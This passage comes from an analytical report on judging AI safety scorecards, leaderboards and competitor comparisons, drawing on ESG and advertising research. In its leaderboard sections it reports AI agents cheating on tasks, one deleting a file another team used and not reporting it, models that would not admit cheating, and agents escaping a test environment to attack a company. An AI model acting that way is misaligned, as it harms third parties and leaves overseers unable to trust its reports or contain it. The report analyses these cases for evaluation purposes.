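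It also offers evidence against the charge of greenwashing. Companies raised their aspirations after the investors had bought in, so the promises weren't made to attract those investors, though they may have been made to keep them. The stronger evidence is that the companies went on to patent more inventions for limiting climate change, since inventing things costs more than writing a policy. But companies with poor results also have more room to improve, so some of them might have improved without promising anything.

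The difference between the drafts matters a great deal for the charge of theatre. According to the 2022 draft, companies that published a policy and got a better rating did not, on average, follow through, while the 2026 draft found that on average they did, but only later. The later finding is little help to a bank about to sign a two-year contract. If Birch publishes a policy on reviewing chat logs today and takes three years to hire the reviewers, its good score describes a service that the bank won't receive during its contract. An investor can wait for the improvement or press for it, but most customers can't.

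### Checking the scores against outside records

*Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared American mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with ordinary funds run by the same managers. It used a measure of conduct that companies don't write themselves, their record of obeying labour and environmental law. The ESG funds held companies with worse records. Those companies were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions, and they emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Companies that voluntarily disclosed more had higher ESG scores, but the scores were unrelated to companies' legal records or actual emissions.

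Raghunandan and Rajgopal also saw little improvement in the years after the funds invested. Bams and van der Kroft reply that they too find little improvement over short periods, and that factories and suppliers take longer to change. Both could be right, but the bank's contract falls within the short period, where the two studies agree.

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) examined KLD's environmental ratings, which listed each company's strengths and concerns separately. The concerns summarized past pollution fairly well, and companies with more of them later polluted slightly more and broke more rules. The strengths predicted neither. This suggests that the concerns are the more trustworthy part of a score, which helps the case for comparisons by competitors a little, because a rival has good reason to list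 them. But KLD didn't compete with the companies it rated, and a rival will probably exaggerate the concerns.

The closest precedent for AI companies' safety pledges may be Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical makers adopted in 1988, four years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and plant safety, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants increased their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same two economists and also from 2013, found that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds.

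One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a buyer should give more credit to promises that the supplier also benefits from keeping. An AI developer has strong reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, but weaker ones to stop a stranger from using the model against a third party. Its reasons to prevent a leak of the bank's customer records fall somewhere in between, and the bank can strengthen them by writing penalties into the contract.

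ESG researchers can compare scores based on disclosure with fines, injury counts and emissions data. No public register of this kind exists for AI suppliers, but anyone with an account can test an AI product directly, which nobody can do with a company's treatment of its workers.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known scorecard of AI developers. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company 35 questions. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

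Seven experts then read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, against a fixed standard. The panel included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each expert could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't trace a mark back to a sentence in a policy, as they can with SaferAI's percentages. The panel did use SaferAI's list of criteria for one of the six domains.

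The index mostly compares companies' safety postures, but four of its indicators cover how models performed on public safety benchmarks, and a fifth covers known incidents and how the company responded. All five are in the domain on current harms, which makes up a sixth of the total.

The Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, so the panel can't easily tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. The Institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It left out how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose this. One reviewer called the domain on current harms "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

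The Institute also found that leaders' reassuring messages diverged from their companies' commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That conclusion counts against its own main source of evidence. The Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. In the newer ESG research, promises turned into results over many years, but these AI companies changed theirs within a few years, before anyone could see whether they would be kept.

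### The grades beside two sets of tests

Two outside organisations have since tested some of the same companies' models. The first is FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, reports how well four models resisted identical attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It estimates how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so a higher figure means better safeguards.

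The second is Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December, publishes results on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

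| Company | Index, overall | Index, information sharing | FAR.AI, estimated cost of defeating the safeguards | Gray Swan, share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | No method found under $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | C | B- | No method found under $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
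| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | D | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grades for information sharing (B-), risk assessment (C+) and current harms (C). Yet in FAR.AI's test, defeating the safeguards of OpenAI's model would cost at least 46 times as much as defeating those of Google's. In Gray Swan's test, Google's best reported model cheated ten times as often as OpenAI's. A bank that relied on the disclosure grade would have missed these differences.

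The grade measures openness, so a mismatch between a company's grade and its conduct isn't really a fault in the grade. Its ten indicators include whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice and whether it answered the Institute's own survey. A company can do both and still release a model with weak safeguards.

### How much four companies can prove

The overall grades appear to match FAR.AI's test results better than the information-sharing grades do. The four companies FAR.AI tested, from highest to lowest overall score, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. FAR.AI's results put them in the same order, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied. However, two of the 24 possible orderings fit those results, so a random ordering would match about 8% of the time.

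The cheating test gives a similar result. Z.ai's model was one of four open-weight models that cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. Judged by each company's best reported model, the order from least to most cheating is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Z.ai, xAI. The index has the same order except that Anthropic comes before OpenAI. Only five of the 120 possible orders (about 4%) would match the test at least this closely.

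These odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. The two tests cover mostly the same companies, so they aren't separate confirmations. The second calculation also depends on using each company's best model. If it used the worst, Google would drop from third place to last, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any other model in the test.

The ranking of companies also depends on which behaviour is tested. Another Gray Swan benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Google did best on it, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. Attackers who made 15 different attempts had a 2.3% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Argon and a 2.5% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Carbon, with the Claude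 models close behind. The chance was 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. Google did badly in FAR.AI's test, but a bank whose assistant reads customers' emails might care more about the prompt injection result than any other.

The comparison also mixes different models and dates. The index's evidence stops in June, FAR.AI's results are from July, and Gray Swan's newest are from November. No model appears in both test columns of the table. The gap between the two companies is much smaller on Gray Swan's measure of resistance to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A single attempt succeeds 1.4% and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Google may have improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, or the two tests may measure different things.

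Some of the agreement between grades and tests could come from money. A large developer can afford staff to write safety documents and build safeguards, so it will tend to do well on both even if the documents have no effect on the safeguards. This hardly matters to a buyer choosing between Anthropic and a company with an F, but it matters a lot when both companies are rich, because their documents may not show which has better safeguards.

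Models from the same company differ a lot, as they did in the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Gemini 4 Neon, while the newer Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. The 4.1% figure is rough, because Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A company's models can also score well on safety tests despite bad conduct. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. Eight days later, its model tied for first place on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and in December its models had the four lowest cheating rates on another leaderboard. These results are compatible with the incident because FAR.AI tested whether outsiders could misuse a model, not whether the model would misbehave on its own, and OpenAI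 had months to work on the cheating. But someone who saw only the two leaderboards would not have known about the incident.

### A third index, and who chose its subjects

*Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces another behavioural score. It combines five tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones on the same subject. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refuses everything can't rank first. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without added safety filters. Its results for closed models are therefore more useful to buyers than the 2025 tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their protections. The results are less useful to a bank that runs an open model behind its own filters.

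Industry partners identified the harms of most concern, and Artificial Analysis limited its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns. Nvidia and Microsoft helped to develop the list of risks behind the index, with support from two dozen other organisations. Several of these companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, AI21 and South Korea's Naver, make models themselves, which matters even if none of them acted badly. The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, on the grounds that the right answer there depends on judgement or context. Artificial Analysis plans to add them later, but for now a bank worried about leaked addresses can't use the score to assess that risk.

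### How independent the testers are

Outside testers have no rival product to promote, but in AI their money, access and skilled staff often come from the companies they test.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control over the results and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. OpenAI, one of the companies on the tracker, appointed Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, to its board in August 2024. The following month he became chair of the board committee that can delay a model's release on safety grounds. InternetUA and Faisal both quote him as a Gray Swan co-founder without mentioning OpenAI.

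Nothing suggests that Kolter influenced the results, and some are evidence against favouritism. Nvidia is Gray Swan's partner, yet its model did worst on prompt injection, while Google's did best. But the test also found that OpenAI's models cheat least, which a sceptic would expect from a firm with this tie to OpenAI. Outsiders can't fully repeat the test, because Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers don't train on them. That is a sound reason, but it means readers must rely on the firm's word. A buyer choosing between OpenAI and Google should want a second source before giving much weight to the gap between their cheating results.

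Gray Swan may also have its own product on the tracker. The tracker's changelog for 2 December lists prompt injection results for a version of Nvidia's model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and the firm has used the name Cygnet for its own line of hardened models. In that row, the tracker comes close to being a comparison produced by a competitor.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit, has a different kind of tie to the companies it ranks. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported that FAR.AI had found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. The following year, models from those two companies came first on its leaderboard. This isn't necessarily bias, since the earlier work may have made their models safer. But both companies had already learned from FAR.AI how it attacks a model, and Google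 and xAI may not have had the same help.

FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards similarly favours leading developers, who are likely to pass because it consists of defences they already use. The standard is reasonable as a minimum because it is achievable, but it can't show whether those developers are safe enough. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure and that it held back some of its attacks.

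The same few testers appear repeatedly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the outside groups that examined one developer's model before release, including Gray Swan and FAR.AI. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether each outside evaluator had financial or governance ties to them or depended on their business. The governance question is presumably meant to identify ties like Kolter's board seat.

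The Institute also has an interest, though not a commercial one, because it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a statement the Institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Institute chose panel members for their lack of conflicts of interest, but one of the seven leads Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The grades will be more useful to a buyer who shares these aims than to one who only wants to know whether a chatbot leaks data.

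Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows how a tester can handle such ties by disclosing them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and, as of the policy's last update, had done no paid evaluations. Some readers will find the combined 38% alarming, but they can take it into account when they read a Transluce report that favours Anthropic. A leaderboard that only calls itself "independent" doesn't give readers that information.

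Evaluators can also depend on a company for access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. These evaluators could see how the company manages risk, which neither a leaderboard nor a policy document can show, but they are there because Anthropic invited them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether arrangements like this will create meaningful oversight.

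The UK's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that doesn't depend on developers' fees, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan's low rates are compatible with this, since a model that cheats in 1% of runs will be caught if the tester runs it often enough. But the two results would look very different in a sales table. A supplier could truthfully print "cheats in 0.8% of runs" beside one model, and a competitor could truthfully print "caught cheating by a government laboratory" beside another that behaves no worse.

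## How buyers read claims made by an interested party

A bank that sees both those sales tables can ask each salesperson about the other's claim. Economists have worked out when this kind of argument between sellers leads a buyer to the right choice. Their answer is the best theoretical case for letting competitors compare each other's safety, and it also suggests where such comparisons will fail.

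### Two sellers with opposite interests

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold facts but can't lie about them, because the decision-maker can check whatever they say.

Suppose Alder and Birch both know how much each product will cost the bank in an average year through leaked personal data and through callers who trick the assistant. The bank doesn't know any of these figures, so it assumes €20,000 for each of them. The true figures are:

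| Expected yearly loss | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal data | €5,000 | €30,000 |
| Callers who trick the assistant | €45,000 | €10,000 |
| Total | €50,000 | €40,000 |

At first, the bank expects to lose €40,000 a year with either supplier. Alder publishes both suppliers' figures for leaks, and the bank then expects to lose €25,000 with Alder and €50,000 with Birch. Birch responds by publishing both suppliers' figures for trickery. The bank's estimates become €50,000 for Alder and €40,000 for Birch, which are both correct, and it chooses Birch.

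The bank got all the facts without needing any expertise, even though it believed every statement it read and never wondered what was missing. This happened because any figure that differed from its assumption favoured one of the sellers, and that seller published it. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* gives the general condition, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it turns out to be.

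Milgrom showed that a sceptical buyer can infer from a single seller's silence what it is hiding. Milgrom and Roberts later found that a well-informed buyer who understands the sellers' motives may not need competition. Competing sellers can still mislead a less capable buyer, unless the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other situations, the buyer needs both competition and scepticism.

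### One investigator or two advocates

In that example the sellers already knew the facts. Usually someone has to find them, and Dewatripont and Tirole explain in *Advocates* (1999) why two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. Their argument applies when an investigator's reward depends on the decision that follows, as a salesperson's commission does.

Suppose a bank plans to split a contract between two suppliers, Alder and Birch, and will drop one only if it learns of a serious fault in that supplier alone. Each supplier has a 40% chance of having a serious fault that a search would uncover, and searching one supplier costs €1,000. The bank hires a consultant who earns a bonus if the bank drops either supplier.

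If the consultant investigates only Alder, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. If he investigates both, he earns it when exactly one has a fault, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search costs him €1,000 and raises his chance of the bonus by only 8 percentage points, so he won't do it for a bonus below €12,500. If he finds a fault in both, he has a reason to hide one, because reporting both leaves the contract split and earns him nothing.

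The bank could instead hire one investigator to look for Alder's faults and another to look for Birch's, and pay each a bonus if the bank drops the supplier they investigated. Each investigator then has a 24% chance of the bonus if they search and no chance if they don't, so a bonus of about €4,200 is enough to get them to search. In a market, the bank doesn't have to pay these bonuses, because suppliers look for each other's faults in order to win the contract.

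The argument depends on both suppliers looking for faults in each other's products. If Birch investigates Alder and nobody investigates Birch, the bank drops Alder 40% of the time, and in 40% of those cases Birch has a fault just as serious. The bank is in roughly this position when only one supplier has a budget for testing its competitors.

### Where safety departs from the theory

The theory applies only to claims that the buyer can check. The bank can check a behavioural comparison by rerunning some of Birch's tricky calls on Alder's assistant, but it can't easily check whether Alder's engineers take warnings seriously or whether Birch reads its chat logs.

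The sellers must also know the facts about each other, so competition won't reveal Alder's internal incident records unless Alder volunteers them. Both conditions favour comparisons based on testing over those based on documents.

Faults that every supplier shares are a bigger problem. Suppose a hidden weakness costs the bank €100,000 a year with either product, while the bank assumes €20,000 as usual. If Birch exposes Alder's weakness, Alder will expose Birch's within the week, and neither will gain an advantage. They may also scare the bank away from AI assistants altogether, so neither supplier mentions the weakness.

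With this weakness included, the true yearly losses are €150,000 for Alder and €140,000 for Birch, but the bank expects €70,000 and €60,000. If an assistant saves the bank €110,000 a year before these losses, the bank buys from Birch and expects to come out €50,000 ahead. Competition led it to the better supplier but kept it from seeing that both would lose it money, and it actually loses €30,000 a year.

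Shared faults are probably common in AI, because developers train their models in similar ways. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, caught all five of the models it tested cheating. Many smaller vendors also build on the same few models. If Alder and Birch both run on the same developer's model, neither gains by pointing out its weaknesses, however fiercely they compete on everything else. Somebody outside the contest has to do it, such as a government laboratory, a university or a company that staffs call centres with people. (OpenAI and Anthropic did report some shared faults in their 2025 tests, but that was a cooperative exercise and not a sales campaign.)

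A rival also has little to gain from exposing harm to people other than the buyer. If a model would help a stranger plan a chemical attack, a bank buying that model loses nothing directly and may not change its order. At best, competition leads sellers to publish the facts buyers would act on, and those may not include the most serious risks.

Finally, the theory requires that buyers be sceptical or that the other seller be able to answer. The experiment by Jin and colleagues showed that people are often too trusting about what a seller leaves out, so the chance to answer matters a good deal. The rated company can answer a public comparison but not a slide in a private sales meeting, and a large company may not bother to answer a small vendor's web page. The bank can fix this by sending Birch's table to Alder and asking for a reply before it decides. That takes one email and brings the situation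 much closer to the one in which the theory works.

### Why naming a competitor can be a sign of quality

The theory so far assumes that nobody can lie. In *With a Little Help from My Enemy*, Barigozzi, Garella and Peitz (2009) argue that a claim about a rival can be believable even when lying is possible, because naming a competitor gives that competitor the right to sue.

In one model, a newcomer enters a market where customers already know the quality of the established product. The newcomer has some private evidence about how good its own product is. It can stay quiet, run a general advertisement, or claim that its product is as good as the established one. Only the comparative claim exposes it to a lawsuit, in which the court can find out the truth. Customers learn nothing from a general advertisement, because a newcomer with a bad product gains as much from it as one with a good product.

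Suppose Birch is the newcomer and would earn an extra €1 million if customers believed that its assistant was as safe as Alder's. If the claim is false, Alder has an 80% chance of noticing, and Birch would then pay €1.5 million in damages and legal costs. A lie would therefore cost Birch €1.2 million on average, more than it would earn. If Birch has good evidence and is 95% sure of its claim, the expected penalty is only 5% × 80% × €1.5 million, or €60,000, so the claim is well worth making. Customers can work this out, so they believe the claim.

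Now suppose Alder would notice a false claim only half the time. The expected penalty for lying falls to €750,000, so lying brings a net gain of €250,000. Birch then has to spend at least €250,000 on the campaign to make its claim credible, because that expense would wipe out a liar's gain. A truthful company has to spend less when its rival is better informed. Barigozzi and colleagues speculate that a newcomer might therefore design its product to be easy for the rival to test. An AI vendor could do something similar by letting competitors test its assistant and publish what they find.

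The model suits some safety claims much better than others. A court could probably settle whether Birch masks as many names as Alder in an agreed set of conversations. It would struggle to judge "we take safety more seriously", or a claim about the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The model also requires the rated company to expect more in damages than it would spend on lawyers, which is doubtful if only a few hundred people read the table. And the claim "as good as the established product" is informative only if customers know how good that product is, and they mostly don't know how safe AI products are.

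Emons and Fluet (2012), in *Non-comparative versus Comparative Advertising of Quality*, model two established companies that know each other's quality, measured from 0 to 1, while customers know neither company's quality. A comparative advertisement reveals the difference. Because it costs money, the better company runs one only if its lead is large enough to win the customers needed to justify the cost. The lead must be at least 2 × θ × γ, where γ is the cost of the advertisement and θ measures how much customers care about things other than quality, such as design. If θ is 2 and γ is 0.05, the minimum lead is 0.2.

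A company scoring 0.9 will publish its lead over one scoring 0.5, but companies scoring 0.9 and 0.85 will both stay quiet, and customers will correctly conclude that the two differ little. Without comparisons, these two companies would both pay to advertise their quality and end up sharing the market almost equally. Emons and Fluet therefore think that comparisons often save money and inform customers better.

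But two companies scoring 0.15 and 0.10 also stay quiet. Customers again conclude, correctly, that the scores are close, and on average they expect each to be 0.5. Neither a comparison nor its absence reveals that both products are terrible. The problem of shared faults therefore arises even in a model where nobody lies and every customer reasons perfectly.

Emons and Fluet also consider companies that can't prove their claims and can only make them look convincing. The more they exaggerate, the more this costs them. The better company always exaggerates, except at the threshold. With the figures above and the paper's formula for the cost of exaggerating, a true lead of 0.4 becomes an advertised lead of about 0.6. Customers who understand how companies exaggerate read 0.6 as 0.4 and aren't fooled, but only evidence can show whether real customers do this.

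### What comparative advertisements do

The evidence suggests that people discount comparisons but still act on them. *Comparative versus noncomparative advertising* (Grewal and Kavanoor, 1997) combined earlier experiments and surveys whose results had disagreed. Advertisements that named a competitor attracted more attention than other advertisements, made the brand and message better known, and increased both intentions to buy and actual purchases. But people found the source less believable and liked the advertisement less.

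So an AI vendor shouldn't assume that a buyer who is skeptical of its comparison table will ignore it. But these results don't show whether people ended up with better products, and most of them probably concern ordinary consumer goods, which buyers can try for themselves. Someone who buys a worse shampoo finds out in a week, while a bank may never find out that the supplier it rejected was less likely to leak its records.

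Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015), in *Push-Me Pull-You*, studied the US market for over-the-counter painkillers, where competitors often attack one another in advertisements. They recorded which brands were named in more than 4,000 television advertisements from 2001 to 2005. Six brands spent about $483 million on attacks, two thirds of it against the market leader, Tylenol. Aleve spent 76% of its advertising budget on attacks and Advil 66%, but Tylenol only 19%.

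The researchers estimated the effect of an attack from how the brands chose to spend their money. A dollar spent on an attack raised the advertiser's own image about half as much as a dollar of ordinary self-promotion. A company that still chooses to attack must therefore be getting the other 50 cents from customers who leave the target. Some of these customers buy a third brand or nothing. If 40% of them switch to the attacker, and the two brands are equally large, the attack must cost the target at least $0.50 ÷ 0.4, or $1.25, for the dollar to be well spent.

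By this method, a dollar Advil spent attacking Tylenol cut Tylenol's profit by about $2. If Tylenol spent an extra dollar praising itself, each competitor lost between 3 and 18 cents. These figures depend on the assumption that the brands knew what their advertising achieved, because the researchers didn't observe individual customers changing their minds.

Brands that nobody attacked also gained. For each dollar Aleve spent attacking Tylenol, Advil's profit rose by 33 cents. The same could happen with AI suppliers. If Birch's table frightens the bank away from Alder, the bank may go to a third supplier that is not in the table and that nobody has tested.

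The researchers then simulated a ban on comparative advertising. Brands advertised much less and all made more profit, but prices and market shares hardly changed, so hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of attacks had mostly cancelled out. If that is right, the attacks did little overall to move customers towards better painkillers or away from them. Attacks won't cancel out when only one side makes them, as is usual when a small AI vendor publishes a table about a large one. Small vendors also have the most to gain from these comparisons, because marketing researchers whom Barigozzi and colleagues cite agree that naming a leading brand makes a little-known brand's advertisement more relevant to buyers.

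The painkiller advertisements did contain information, however. In earlier work on the same industry, summarised by Emons and Fluet, Anderson and his colleagues found that comparative advertisements contained significantly more information than self-promoting ones, and that brands with better characteristics included more of it. Emons and Fluet's model predicts that only the better company will publish a comparison, but all the painkiller brands did. Emons and Fluet's explanation is that quality has several dimensions and each brand advertises the ones where it does well. The same is true of safety, as Alder's and Birch's competing tables showed.

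### Money follows simple labels

*Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) uses a natural experiment to measure how much money a rating can move. In March 2016 the investment research company Morningstar published sustainability ratings for more than 20,000 mutual funds holding over $8 trillion. The best 10% of funds got five globes and the worst 10% got one. The paper compares the money that entered and left the funds before and after publication.

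Before the ratings, the five-globe and one-globe funds had been attracting money at similar rates. Over the next 11 months, the five-globe funds gained $24 billion to $32 billion because of their rating, or about 4% of their size. The one-globe funds lost $12 billion to $15 billion because of theirs, or about 6% of their size. The ratings had no significant effect on funds with two, three or four globes.

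Morningstar had also published each fund's exact score and its percentile among similar funds, but investors largely ignored both. So a fund just inside the top tenth attracted extra money that a nearly identical fund just outside it didn't. Buyers may well read a safety scorecard the same way. SaferAI's one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could matter a lot to a buyer who remembers only which company came first.

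Morningstar's fund ratings contained no new information. They condensed scores that the ESG agency Sustainalytics had based on public documents into a form that investors could take in at a glance. Bams and van der Kroft found that Sustainalytics' ratings reflect companies' promises more than their performance, so much of the money that investors moved in response to Morningstar's ratings probably went to funds whose companies disclosed more.

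Hartzmark and Sussman also asked business students and online workers what they expected from funds with different ratings. Participants expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns at lower risk. Five-globe funds didn't do better over the 11 months, though that is a short period. Participants seem to have let a good rating in one area raise their opinion of others, much as ESG analysts do. A buyer who sees a high safety score might likewise assume that the product is more accurate or reliable, and the seller would have little reason to correct her.

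Morningstar didn't sell funds that competed with the ones it rated, so the study can't show how investors would have reacted to a rating from an interested party. They might have discounted it. Morningstar did supply data for the study, and Sussman sat on one of its advisory boards. The paper discloses both ties on its first pages.

### Does it help to know who is paying?

That kind of disclosure is the standard remedy for a conflict of interest, but its effect on readers is less reliable than it seems. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it by asking people to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. They got advice from people who could examine the jars closely.

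In one experiment, advisers suggested dollar amounts to guessers who earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who also earned more for accurate guesses suggested an average of $16.48. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested $20.16 if the guessers didn't know about this conflict of interest, and $24.16 if the guessers had been told. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2 more, half of the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their guesses worse.

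*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a later paper by the same researchers (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), explores two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers expect listeners to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate, and they feel that a fair warning has given them permission to exaggerate. Both reasons could easily apply to a vendor's marketing team. Buyers know that Birch wrote its own table, so its team may feel free to push every judgement a little further than it would in a report under a neutral name.

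The later experiments also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. For the bank, this means reading Birch's table beside an independent scorecard that covers the same subjects, because the bank can't judge how much to discount Birch's claims just from knowing that Birch is biased.

Studies disagree about whether disclosure backfires, and the results may depend on how obvious the experimenters make the dishonesty. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Buyers find it much harder to discount the claims of a salesperson who sincerely believes her product is safer, as most salespeople probably do.

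Competition between advisers may protect people better than compulsory disclosure does. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is encouraging for safety comparisons published by competitors, but a client can eventually count the coins in a jar, while an adviser's reputation for judging AI safety suffers only if somebody discovers that the judgement was wrong.

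Authorship is also less visible in practice than in laboratory experiments. Fini's ranking of support chatbots is titled like a magazine's buying guide, and a reader who arrives from a search engine may not notice that the site is Fini's. If an employee then copies the table into a presentation for the bank's board, Fini's name may be left out.

### Organisations that buy AI

The people in these studies were choosing painkillers or investment funds, or estimating the value of a coin jar. None of the studies observed a company choosing an AI supplier, and there are reasons to expect such a buyer to behave differently. A bank, for example, has security staff who can read an audit report, sends suppliers questionnaires, can ask for a trial, and needs several people to approve the contract. This makes it more like the well-informed, sceptical buyer in Milgrom and Roberts' theory, who hardly needs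 competing sellers to choose well.

Hartzmark and Sussman's results are a reason not to rely on this too heavily. They found that money in fund share classes meant for institutions, such as pension schemes, followed the globes about as much as other money did, even though professional investors could have used the detailed scores. Some of these investors may have had rules or clients that pushed them towards well-rated funds. Someone buying AI might be in a similar position, since a procurement manager can more easily defend having chosen the top-rated supplier if something goes wrong.

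These studies don't show whether teams buying AI look at safety rankings at all or, if they do, whether they look early enough to affect the shortlist or only to justify a choice they have already made. Price, existing contracts and the software staff already use may decide the purchase long before anyone reads a ranking. Surveys could answer part of this, but buyers may overstate to researchers how much they care about safety.

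An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give several hundred purchasing managers the same comparison of Alder and Birch, with Birch's name on some copies, a university's on others and none on the rest. Some copies could mark missing evidence with a red cross and others with "unknown". If managers chose Birch about as often regardless of the name on the table, they would not be allowing for its source. A second round could include Alder's reply to measure how much it reduces the table's effect.

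The AI Safety Index comes out on known dates, as Morningstar's globes did, so a researcher with access to contract records could check whether companies spent more or less on an AI supplier after its grade changed. This test would be harder than the one with mutual funds because companies sign AI contracts for a year or more, new models come out every few weeks, and only a handful of suppliers get a grade, compared with more than 20,000 funds.

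## How rated companies respond

Suppose Birch's table gives Alder a red cross for its defences against callers who try to trick the assistant, and Alder expects to lose contracts because of it. Alder could build better defences. If it already has good ones that it hasn't publicised, it could publish a description of them. It could put up a page about its commitment to robust AI and change nothing else. Or it could do nothing, except perhaps accuse Birch of bias.

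These responses are easy to confuse from outside, because a new page may appear on Alder's website in three of the four cases. The bank could tell them apart if someone had made the same tricky calls before the table came out and again some months later.

| What Alder did | Tricky calls before | Tricky calls after | New page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its practice | Often worked | Seldom work | Perhaps |
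| Published an existing practice | Seldom worked | Seldom work | Yes |
| Published an empty page | Often worked | Often work | Yes |
| Ignored or attacked the table | Either | No change | No |

A company that attacks its rater may still have been rated unfairly. Mistral's complaint about the AI Safety Index, for example, was partly right. Researchers who study hundreds of companies rarely have such clear tests, so they look at how quickly each company responded, at records the companies don't write themselves, and at similar companies that weren't rated.

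### Marks that rise within a month
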